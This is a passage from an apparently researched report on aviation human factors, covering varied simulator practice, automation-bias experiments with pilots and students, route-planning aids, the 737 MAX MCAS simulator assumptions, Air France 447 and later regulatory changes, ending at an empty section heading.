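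In one control test, both groups landed before and after the practice with a fixed rudder they had been told about. The groups did not differ, so better hand-flying doesn't explain the result. Three pilots in the varied group had briefly lost roll control during practice, which may have taught them something useful, but the difference in landings remained statistically significant without them.

Varied practice did not clearly make the pilots quicker to identify a fault. In the main test, both groups took a little over 20 seconds on average to name the engine failure. The varied group named the rudder failure in 11 seconds and the other group in 24, but so few pilots called it out correctly that the difference could be chance. Varied practice had a clearer benefit for handling the airplane. As they slowed for landing, pilots in the varied group used much less power on the working engine,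 which kept the thrust closer to balanced.

The other control test more closely resembles false advice. Starting at liftoff, the speed indicator fell another knot below the true speed every second. The failure was silent, but a pilot could catch it by comparing the reading with the airplane's angle, rate of climb or speed over the ground. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to name the problem and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

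Of the 19 pilots with a valid run, 18 noticed the instrument drift. They took about two minutes, although the researchers had asked them to report any problem as soon as they noticed it. In that time, a drift of a knot a second became a large error. Half an hour of varied practice with engines and rudders did not make pilots doubt an instrument measurably sooner. However, with groups of ten, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the researchers had included it to check that the groups were alike, not to measure skepticism.

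The main test also came shortly after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the advantage lasts. *Startle Effect Management*, from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), describes a larger project in which NLR and the airline KLM developed a technique for regaining composure after a surprise. NLR taught it to 40 KLM pilots, who became better at collecting information after an unexpected event. The project suggests that pilots would need more repetition for the training to work well over time. NLR also argues against tying such training to particular events, because almost anything can surprise a crew.

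Research published in 2025 raises the same concern but adds less direct evidence about surprise. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* assumes that training cannot cover every situation a pilot will meet, and treats the urgency of an event and the familiarity of the flight as separate influences. Szawranskyj and Choudhury (2025), in *Pilot Training Modalities in Aviation*, reviewed 22 studies and concluded that simulators should move beyond fixed scripts. This agrees with the Dutch result, but the review ranges from fatigue programs to checklist training and found few evaluations of long-term outcomes, so it does not show how much varied practice improves recognition, or for how long.

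### How a check becomes predictable

Proficiency checks are predictable partly because the rules prescribe set maneuvers and partly because time is short. In NASA's *Training for Emergencies*, which collects comments from participants at a symposium on emergencies, one participant complained, "We train for the event, not the situation," and described simulator periods so full of required items that instructors had to keep repositioning the simulated airplane to fit them in.

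Pilots also tell one another what to expect. One participant described a tradition at one airline in which each class of new pilots gives the next a book that names the examiners and lists the questions and simulator problems each one gives. The participant said the company and its training center both knew about the book. Another participant said crews benefit less from LOFT when they hear about the events beforehand, and wanted airlines to change the flights often or let the instructor choose the events.

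These are anonymous remarks from people who chose to comment, so they show that check content circulates in some places but not how common this is. Pilots can pass it on without intending to cheat, because colleagues naturally talk about a hard day in the simulator, and the effect on the score is the same either way. Once candidates know that an examiner always fails the right engine just after takeoff, the examiner is testing something different.

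Set maneuvers may also direct attention to the wrong cause. In training, the standard reason for abandoning a takeoff is engine failure, yet Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* found engine trouble behind only two of 175 reports of high-speed aborted takeoffs by business jets in a NASA incident database. The reports don't cover airliners in the same way, but a pilot who has rehearsed only engine failures has had little practice recognizing other causes. Adding more set maneuvers can help only up to a point. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that advanced aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to write a procedure for each.

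### What an expected failure still proves

Standard checks have advantages. If every pilot faces the same engine failure, an airline can compare them fairly, and can compare this year's pilots with last year's. Some people at the NASA symposium wanted more uniformity. One worried that the amount of emergency training varied between airlines. Another said that outside examiners who don't know an airline's procedures may fail a pilot who would otherwise have passed.

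Announced tests are also good for finding people who have not learned the procedure. In the Dutch stall experiment, nine of the 20 pilots failed to switch off the automatic throttle early even when they knew the stall was coming. Those pilots needed more practice, and an announced test was enough to show it. Failing an announced test is therefore strong evidence that someone has a problem, though passing one is weaker evidence that they don't.

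Drills also seem to help in real emergencies that match them. Kinney describes a study in which experienced pilots rated US Air Force accident reports. Crews made their best decisions when they had practiced the whole situation, and in those cases more flying hours went with better performance. That link disappeared when a practiced malfunction occurred as part of an unfamiliar emergency. The sample leaves out crews who avoided an accident, but the pattern fits what Casner's team saw in the simulator.

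The gap between the two kinds of test can be written as a product:

P(handles it) = P(recognizes it) × P(responds correctly, once recognized).

When a failure is announced, nearly all pilots recognize it, so the score measures only whether they respond correctly. Suppose 95 percent of pilots respond correctly once they recognize a problem, but only 70 percent recognize it without a prompt. About 95 percent would pass the announced check, but only about 67 percent would handle the problem unprompted. Further drilling that raised correct responses to 99 percent would increase that figure to 69 percent, while raising recognition from 70 to 85 percent would increase it to 81 percent.

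Recognizing the problem is an even larger part of the task when the problem is false advice. A pilot who recognizes a stall still has to fly the recovery, but a pilot who realizes that a recommended airport is closed often only has to pick another. Announcing that the next recommendation will be wrong would therefore remove most of the test.

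## Simulator experiments with false warnings and bad route advice

In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist working with NASA, published an experiment with Linda Skitka and two other colleagues in which they gave airline pilots a false warning. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point, the screen that lists faults reported an engine fire, but the other fire indications stayed normal. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five such indications. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, according to the trade publication Aviation Today.

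On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots gave answers that would have passed a written exam. They wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Some of the pilots also remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, call this "phantom memory" and attribute it to a tendency to see what one expects to see. It complicates grading a rehearsal by interviewing people afterwards, because a pilot may sincerely report having checked the fire against other evidence when there was none.

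Part of the result may come from the simulator. Engine fires are common in simulators but very rare in airline service. A pilot who expects trouble will notice a real failure sooner, as the crews in Thomas's study did, but will also find a false fire message easier to believe. Simulator tests may therefore overstate how often false warnings would fool pilots, even though they understate how often pilots would miss real faults. A pilot could also argue that shutting down a healthy engine does less harm than ignoring a burning one, though these pilots didn't give that reason on the questionnaire.

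Aviation Today also describes a separate study in which 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed the fault automatically. This suggests that the aid changed what pilots did, and that they weren't just quick to shut engines down.

Mosier and colleagues report that more experienced pilots were more prone to automation bias. They also cite an experiment in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on an automated system after it had failed. One plausible reason is that experienced pilots have seen thousands of correct messages and very few false ones.

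### An aid that was right 94 percent of the time

Skitka ran a simpler experiment that compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Eighty undergraduates used a desktop program that simulates some of a pilot's tasks. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge moved into its red zone. Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all.

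Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six, such as reporting that a gauge was in the red when it wasn't. Skitka puts its reliability at 94 percent for announcing events and 94 percent for giving correct instructions. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The students could therefore have caught every error by looking at the right part of the screen.

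The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of them. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Of the 39 students in that analysis, nine followed all six and one followed none. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

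Splitting the totals by event type shows how both results can be true. Skitka doesn't give the unaided students' score on the six events where the aid gave a wrong instruction, but the totals imply it was about six out of six.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
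| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6.2 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. This raised their total score out of 100, but that total gives a missed waypoint call the same weight as a needless engine shutdown, which an airline would consider much worse. If the mistakes the aid caused were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented (11.2 divided by 6.2), the students would have been better off without it.

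If every error were equally serious and people kept behaving as these students did, the aid would stop being useful once it was wrong on about one event in five. In practice, people would probably notice that many errors and start checking the aid more.

An airline that measured only overall performance would have bought this aid without noticing the problem. But an evaluator would have concluded that the aid only did harm if the test had covered just the 12 planted errors. A rehearsal therefore needs ordinary events as well, both to show where the aid helps and to measure false rejections.

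The same figures give a rough estimate of how well the students told good instructions from bad. They caught 35 percent of the wrong ones and failed to respond correctly to just under 6 percent of the right ones. In signal detection theory, this gives a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 2.5 for the imaginary staff officer who caught 80 percent. The 6 percent must include slips and slow reactions as well as deliberate refusals, so the students' true sensitivity may have been somewhat higher.

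On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, which was too low, so they weren't following it out of a belief that it was infallible. Skitka found that students who felt the aid had taken over some of their responsibility followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. Those who gave higher estimates of its error rate followed fewer wrong instructions, but this is hard to interpret because they made their estimates after the trials, when students who had caught more errors naturally knew of more.

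(Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 percent. That looks like a slip, since 65 percent is the rate at which they followed wrong instructions. They missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, which is also the figure in Aviation Today.)

### Did they look and disbelieve, or never look?

A person who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and trusted the computer more. The first person needs a reason to check, while the second needs to learn how far to trust each source.

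Skitka tried to separate these explanations by showing people a computer's advice and conflicting gauge readings at the same time. Seventy students read about a twin-engine airplane that shakes after a loud bang, with a smell of smoke in the cockpit. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning that engine off, but the gauges indicate that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student made the choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges, and with an airport either nearby or far away.

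The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer, and the distance to the airport made no difference. Skitka concludes that the students in the simulated flights probably had not looked at the gauges, since people who were shown the conflicting evidence used it sensibly.

Responses clustered into two groups, one favoring the computer and the other favoring the gauges. Among the personality traits Skitka measured, only closed-mindedness was associated with a preference for the computer, and the correlation was weak (0.26).

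This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from a written exercise. The students had no joystick to manage and no time pressure, and they knew the exact reliability of each source, which pilots almost never do. A busy pilot might still glance at a normal gauge and discount it. If the organizers of a rehearsal place the contradicting evidence next to the false advice, most people will probably use it, and the exercise will overstate how well they would do when the evidence is on another screen.

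### What helped, and whom it helped

If most of these errors come from not looking, a second person should help. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Skitka also tested three kinds of training and an on-screen prompt. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The pairs did no better than the individuals on either kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same result in their journal article on these crews. Across the experiment, students followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54 percent. If two people checked independently and either could stop the error, a pair would follow only about 29 percent (0.54 × 0.54), so the second student wasn't acting as an independent check.

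The design may partly explain this, because the copilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through and only the pilot pressed the buttons. Real copilots are busy too, but airlines train them to challenge the captain, and these students had no such training. NASA ran a parallel simulator study with professional pilots in two-person crews, and Skitka reports that automation bias persisted there as well. That study had no pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot reduced errors.

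Telling people to check did not work either. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. The "must" group followed 3.31 wrong instructions on average and the "could" group 3.84, a difference that could be due to chance. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, right or wrong. This prompt had no measurable effect, and because it appeared every time, it did not show students which instructions to check.

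Teaching students about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other. One group was taught that people tend to rely too much on decision aids, what the two kinds of error are, and how to prevent each. On average, they followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43 percent), fewer than either of the other groups. The lesson made no difference to how many unannounced events they missed. A wrong instruction gives a trained person something to be suspicious of, but when the aid is silent, the person has to keep scanning the gauges without a cue.

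The lesson may also have made the students less willing to follow instructions in general. Skitka's results for this experiment cover only the two kinds of error, so they don't show whether the trained students ignored more correct instructions. The students were tested straight after the training, and an airline would want to know whether the effect lasted until the next recurrent check.

Mosier and colleagues are cautious about training of this kind. Their review of research found that warning people about a bias is usually not enough, and that feedback on actual decisions works better. They also describe an attempt to reduce confirmation bias by having people list competing hypotheses and the evidence for each. This method helped only people with no previous experience of intelligence analysis, so what works for students may not work for professionals.

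Experiments on accountability support the same conclusion. In one study, researchers made some students feel answerable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Those students made fewer errors of both kinds, checked the aid's instructions more often, and responded no more slowly. This is encouraging because the usual objection to checking is that it takes time.

Mosier's team tried the same thing with airline pilots in the 1998 experiment. They told one group that they would monitor how the pilots used the automation, record their performance and ask them to justify their decisions in an interview. To make the other group think they were not being monitored, the team told them that the data-collection computer had broken down, and let them see that the observers' screens were off and the video camera was pointing away from them.

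The difference in treatment had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. But regardless of group, pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and missed fewer unannounced problems. Mosier and colleagues suggest that feeling personally responsible makes pilots check. Careful pilots may instead both check more and describe themselves as accountable, which the experiment can't rule out because it randomly assigned the instructions but not the feeling of accountability.

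It is also possible that the pilots in the second group never stopped feeling watched. They were professionals in a research simulator, and a broken computer may not have persuaded them that nobody cared how they flew. In that case, both groups felt observed, and all the pilots were probably more careful than they would be on an ordinary flight.

### A route between two thunderstorms

Pilots can find out whether an engine is on fire by checking a gauge that is never wrong. A bad plan is harder to catch, because the computer may get every fact right but leave out something important. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested this in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* with 30 airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 commercial hours. Each pilot used a planning tool to choose a new route around bad weather on four imaginary flights.

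The tool came in three versions, with ten pilots assigned to each. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route point by point and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had all these features and also displayed a recommended route as soon as the pilot opened the problem. The researchers told these pilots that they could accept the recommendation, keep the original route or make up their own.

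The computer's built-in weakness was that it treated the weather forecast as certain. This did no serious harm on three of the flights, but on the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio it led the computer to make a bad recommendation, an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and the two could have merged while the airplane was between them.

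The table shows how many of the ten pilots using each version went the way the computer recommended, or would have recommended if asked.

| Flight | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago (reasonable route) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet (good route) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio (poor route) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans (reasonable route) | 5 | 5 | 7 |

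Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the poor recommendation accepted it, compared with one of the ten who drew their own routes. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe this as four times as many pilots. The ratio is correct, but four pilots against one is weak evidence. If the interface version had made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur about 15 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the four-in-ten acceptance rate runs from about 12 to 74 percent.

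The Portland flight is better evidence that the tool changed how pilots thought, even though its recommendation there was acceptable. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a recommendation took the computer's route, which passed close to a storm. Of the ten who drew their own routes, only two chose the same one, and six chose a path farther north in case the storm moved. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

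Layton and colleagues asked the pilots to think aloud, which let them trace how this happened. Pilots who drew a route had to choose each leg, and for one leg they had to zoom in on the map. There they could see how close the shorter path came to the storm, and they began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Most pilots with a ready-made route looked at it on the national map, decided it seemed fine and never zoomed in. The researchers had not foreseen this effect on the Portland flight, and they remark that they had made the same mistake as the pilots by not thinking hard enough about uncertain weather.

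On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups, so those who accepted the bad route had not simply obeyed the computer. Several drew the better western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast near its end. They then went back to the computer's route and examined it less critically. One of them said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

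An evaluator watching that pilot would probably have given him credit for checking, because he compared the routes, looked up the weather and considered an alternative. But he never asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong, which was the one question that mattered. A grade sheet for route advice therefore needs to list the particular weakness in the advice, so that the evaluator can record whether anyone raised it.

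Requiring people to do the work themselves doesn't prevent every bad choice. One pilot in the sketching group chose the route between the storms without any suggestion from the computer. He had planned one leg at a time and never compared the two sides as a whole. Another flew around the weather to the east, burning 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. On the Oakland flight, four of the ten sketching pilots went south into headwinds, which added about eight minutes and burned 3 percent more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. Nearly everyone who could ask the computer went north.

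Like Skitka's aid, the route tool usually improved the result but did harm when it was wrong. If the other three recommendations are counted as acceptable, pilots with the automatic version rejected acceptable recommendations about 13 percent of the time and the poor one 60 percent of the time, so they evidently had some ability to tell the difference. These percentages are only a rough indication, because there were ten pilots and a single bad recommendation.

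Even the 13 percent may not all be mistakes. On the New Orleans flight, a third of the 30 pilots went south of the storm, accepting three more minutes and about 2 percent more fuel for a wider margin of safety. Layton and colleagues don't consider either choice wrong. Anyone who plants route advice in a rehearsal has to decide beforehand which plans are unacceptable, preferably with several experts who have not seen the computer's answer. Otherwise the false rejection rate will include people who had a different but defensible view of the risk.

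### Whether it matters when the advice appears

Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reports on tests of the three versions with 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. Smith concludes that a recommendation shown while people are still working out the problem for themselves can influence how they understand the situation and judge the alternatives. A poor recommendation can lead them strongly toward a poor decision.

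The thinking-aloud evidence makes this believable. A pilot who already has a route on the screen tends to look for problems with it, and may overlook something that would have been obvious when planning a route from scratch. The pilot numbers are weaker evidence about timing. The automatic and on-request versions differed mainly in whether the recommendation appeared unasked at the start, and on the San Antonio flight four pilots chose the bad route with the automatic version and three with the on-request version. Researchers would need about 350 pilots in each group to reliably detect a real difference between 40 and 30 percent.

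A larger difference would be much easier to detect. If early advice raised the share of pilots choosing a bad route from 10 to 40 percent, about 30 pilots per group would usually be enough to show it. The most direct test would give every pilot the same recommendation but show it to half of them only after they had committed to their own first plan. If this order helped, airlines could adopt it fairly cheaply, though they would lose some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

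Layton and colleagues suggest a different remedy: the computer offers the best route on each side of the storm and the pilot chooses. They expect this to make pilots look at the weather more closely. But they warn that pilots may fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

### From test bed to airline dispatch desk

Computer-generated route advice has since become part of ordinary airline work. Alaska Airlines began a six-month trial of an AI planning program called Flyways in mid-2020, then signed a multiyear contract that began in January 2021, according to Aerospace America. While a dispatcher plans a flight, the program suggests improvements, such as a small course change that would save seven minutes. Dispatchers accepted 32 percent of its suggestions during the trial.

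That is far lower than the share of pilots who accepted reasonable routes in the 1990s experiments, but Layton's pilots had a storm ahead of them and had to act. A dispatcher who ignores a suggestion to save seven minutes still has a good flight plan. The dispatcher may also know that air traffic control won't approve the change, or may be too busy to consider it.

An acceptance rate can't show how well dispatchers judge the advice unless someone also determines which suggestions were good. The dispatchers could have been almost perfect judges if 35 percent of the suggestions were worth taking, but if 90 percent were, they rejected at least 64 percent of the good ones, which would be severe algorithm aversion. The airline could learn more by having experts review a random sample of both accepted and rejected suggestions. If dangerous advice is rare, the sample would still reveal little about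 it, so an offline test would have to supply it.

The percentages from the 1990s come from tests of that era's aids and shouldn't be used as estimates for AI assistants today. Skitka's aid displayed short instructions that a student could quickly check against a gauge. Layton's tool couldn't account for the possibility that a forecast was wrong. A current assistant can compare forecasts, propose several routes and explain its choice in ordinary language, so it should avoid some of the mistakes that misled those pilots. When it does make a mistake, its explanation could expose a false assumption, or it could make the plan more persuasive and give the pilot less reason to examine it closely.

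People also see errors less often when the advice is better. Skitka's students met 12 in little more than an hour, whereas someone using a good assistant might go months without an important one. Errors that rare would probably be easier to miss, as rare items are in baggage screening. The old error rates could be too high for current tools, because the tools are better, or too low, because their users see so few mistakes.

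Automation bias persists with newer equipment. In 2024, Kahn and colleagues included incidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft among their three case studies, and recommended changes to training, design and working procedures. The experiments here support combining these changes more than relying on any one of them. Teaching students about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other, and the design of a planning tool affected whether experienced pilots considered that the weather forecast might be wrong.

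## The Boeing 737 MAX simulator tests that left out most of the alerts

Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX evaluated the airplane's design rather than a crew's performance. While developing the airplane, Boeing simulated a fault in a new flight control system to judge how dangerous the fault would be. That judgment depended on predicting how airline pilots would respond, but the simulation reproduced only part of what the real fault would do. In 2018 and 2019, two 737 MAX airplanes crashed after the real fault occurred, killing 346 people.

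### How one bad sensor caused several problems

The new system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

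MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The airplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight, according to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the first crash from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. If that sensor read far too high, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight.

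Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, which adjust the stabilizer so that pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling the wheel. But MCAS would start again five seconds later if the reading was still high. To stop it completely, pilots had to disconnect the stabilizer's electric controls with two cutout switches, and they then had to adjust the stabilizer by hand.

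The same false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It distorted the airspeed and altitude shown on one side of the cockpit, triggering messages that the two sides disagreed. So a crew would have a false stall warning and unreliable instruments from takeoff, and MCAS would start pushing the nose down once they retracted the flaps.

### What Boeing simulated

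The US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part in both crash investigations, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing made the simulated stabilizer move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the control column getting heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading, so the pilots got no stick shaker or disagreement messages.

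Boeing said it was studying how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS movement, whatever had caused it. One test could then cover every fault that moves the stabilizer the same way, but only if pilots respond to the movement the same way whatever else is happening in the cockpit.

Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions, among others, which it used for flight controls on all its models:

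- Pilots will readily recognize an uncommanded movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, for example by retrimming.
- Crews will follow the memorized procedures they have trained on.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. The FAA's flight-test guide told manufacturers to assume that a pilot "will take immediate action" to reduce such forces. KNKT adds that Boeing assumed crews would respond within three seconds, which also followed FAA guidance.

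In the simulator, the pilots let the stabilizer move as far as MCAS could move it, and further, before they began to recover. That is a good way to find out whether pilots can regain control. But Boeing in effect assumed that pilots would recognize the problem, and the test revealed little about whether they would, because these pilots evidently knew what was coming and waited.

Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. In the first tests, in late 2012, MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed. KNKT gives conflicting accounts of whether Boeing then tried the larger movement in the simulator. It writes in one passage that pilots did so and rated it a minor hazard, and in another that Boeing never simulated it.

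Boeing did not consider repeated activations in its hazard assessment either. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed them, but judged them no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would correct each one with trim. At the new limit, two uncorrected activations were enough to move the stabilizer fully nose-down.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major hazard may reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload. Because of this rating, Boeing did not have to do the detailed failure analyses required for a hazardous rating, and MCAS was allowed to depend on one sensor.

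A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one must be rarer than once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that the MAX had one sensor failure per million hours, which would meet the limit for a major failure but not for a hazardous one. That estimate is based on a single failure in a small fleet, and KNKT's figures for all 737s suggest a rate closer to one in 10 million hours. Even so, to do the detailed analyses, Boeing would have had to trace what a single bad sensor could do.

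### What the three crews saw and did

The table compares the simulator test with the two accident flights and the flight before the first accident, on which the same airplane had the same fault.

| | Simulator test | Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left angle-of-attack reading | No fault simulated | About 20° above the right | About 20° above the right | About 59° above the right |
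| Stick shaker | Absent | Whole flight | Most of the flight | Most of the flight |
| Airspeed and altitude disagreement messages | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Cutout switches | Available but considered unnecessary | Used after 3 min 40 s | Not used | Used, then apparently reversed |
| Result | Rated "major" | Landed safely | 189 people died | 157 people died |

On Lion Air 043, the captain compared the displays, concluded that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the airplane was diving, and the first officer said the control column was too heavy. The captain then noticed that the stabilizer was moving by itself and used the cutout switches. MCAS had activated 12 times by then. A few minutes later he turned the switches back on, saw the problem return and turned them off again. In the maintenance log he reported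 the disagreement messages, but not the stick shaker or his use of the switches.

A different crew flew the airplane the next morning. The captain called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and the first officer had trouble finding the checklist. He was still reading it when MCAS began pushing the nose down, which it did more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept countering it with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to undo what MCAS had done. Meanwhile, the captain was telling the air traffic controller that their instruments all showed different altitudes. The force on the column rose above 100 pounds, and the crew could no longer hold the airplane up.

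The Ethiopian crew's airline had more information, because Boeing had told all 737 MAX operators about MCAS four months earlier, according to the NTSB. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots specific instructions but had not required formal training. After MCAS activated twice, the pilots discussed the cutout switches and used them. But the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

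Boeing was partly right about how pilots would respond. Both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column within about three seconds of the first activation. But they did not consistently trim away the force, and only one crew recognized a runaway stabilizer, which is a stabilizer that keeps moving without a command.

KNKT gives several reasons why the runaway was hard to recognize. A typical runaway is continuous, while MCAS kept stopping and starting. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed the system so that this did not work while MCAS was active. The noise of the stick shaker may also have masked the sound of the trim wheel.

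The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. If 95 percent of crews responded as Boeing assumed, three crews in a row would fail to do so only about once in 8,000 times. This calculation is a little unfair to Boeing, because the flights were not independent and a crew that handled the fault easily might have attracted no attention. But three failures are still hard to reconcile with the assumption that pilots would respond reliably.

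Three flights can't show how much of the trouble came from the extra alerts. The Lion Air crews also had a harder time diagnosing the problem because their manuals did not describe MCAS. According to Aviation Week, the NTSB later commented that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered by managing the event properly under existing procedures. That may be true, but it doesn't make Boeing's prediction right, because its rating depended on what crews would actually do.

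### Air France 447

The loss of Air France Flight 447 shows a similar mismatch in pilot training. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had clogged its speed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots' control inputs led to a stall that they never recognized. All 228 people on board died.

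The crew had trained in the simulator, but on a scenario they already knew. Werfelman (2012), in *Expect the Unexpected*, quotes the final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, in which investigators criticized the exercises as repetitive and well known to crews. The failure happened at cruising altitude, and according to the magazine *Flying*, the copilots had received no high-altitude training in dealing with unreliable airspeed or flying by hand.

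The real failure also produced confusing signals. The pilots saw several messages about separate effects of the blocked probes, but none about the blockage itself. The stall warning cut out whenever the angle of attack became extreme. It could therefore stop as the stall got worse and start again as the airplane began to recover, which would have misled a pilot who took silence as a good sign.

The French investigators recommended more realistic simulation of abnormal situations and wanted training to include surprise, which the 747 experiments suggest can impair pilots' responses. But surprise alone would not have reproduced this accident, because an unannounced exercise with a simple speed failure would still have left out the misleading messages and the intermittent stall warning.

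### What regulators have changed

In 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to reassess existing airplanes, accounting for every alert that could accompany a fault. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and to require systems that help crews see which problem to deal with first. A joint FAA and industry study had found in 2002 that manufacturers had no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

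In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told US senators that the process used to evaluate MCAS was still in use for other aircraft. The following year, Congress passed a certification reform law that directs the FAA to make manufacturers disclose how a system could fail if, like MCAS, it can change an airplane's flight path without a command from the crew.

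Manufacturers must also report changes that would materially alter what they have disclosed. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a policy notice signed in March 2026, counts changes that could undermine an assumption about human factors among these. Such a requirement would have been useful in 2016, when Boeing told FAA flight-test staff about the more powerful MCAS but did not update the stabilizer's safety assessment. As a result, the agency's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. The notice is interim guidance, and the FAA is still writing the binding rule.

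The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardized the criteria that manufacturers use to assess systems, including flight controls. The agency has also replaced the safety assessment guidance that Boeing followed for the MAX.

Once an assumption is disclosed, a regulator can question it, but someone still has to test it. The 2026 notice does not prescribe a simulator test for this. The FAA's guidance list, *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, updated in September 2025, includes no document specifically about validating pilot responses, but the list is not fully current and still shows safety-assessment guidance that has been replaced.

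The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry group, has reviewed the recommendations that followed the MAX crashes, including those on pilot response time and on choosing representative pilots (GAMA, 2023). Its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page also lists a 2024 method for predicting crew errors. In December 2025, the group sent regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil a guide to choosing test pilots, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (GAMA, 2025). These are proposals, which manufacturers need not follow unless a regulator adopts them.

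### Simulating the cause of false advice

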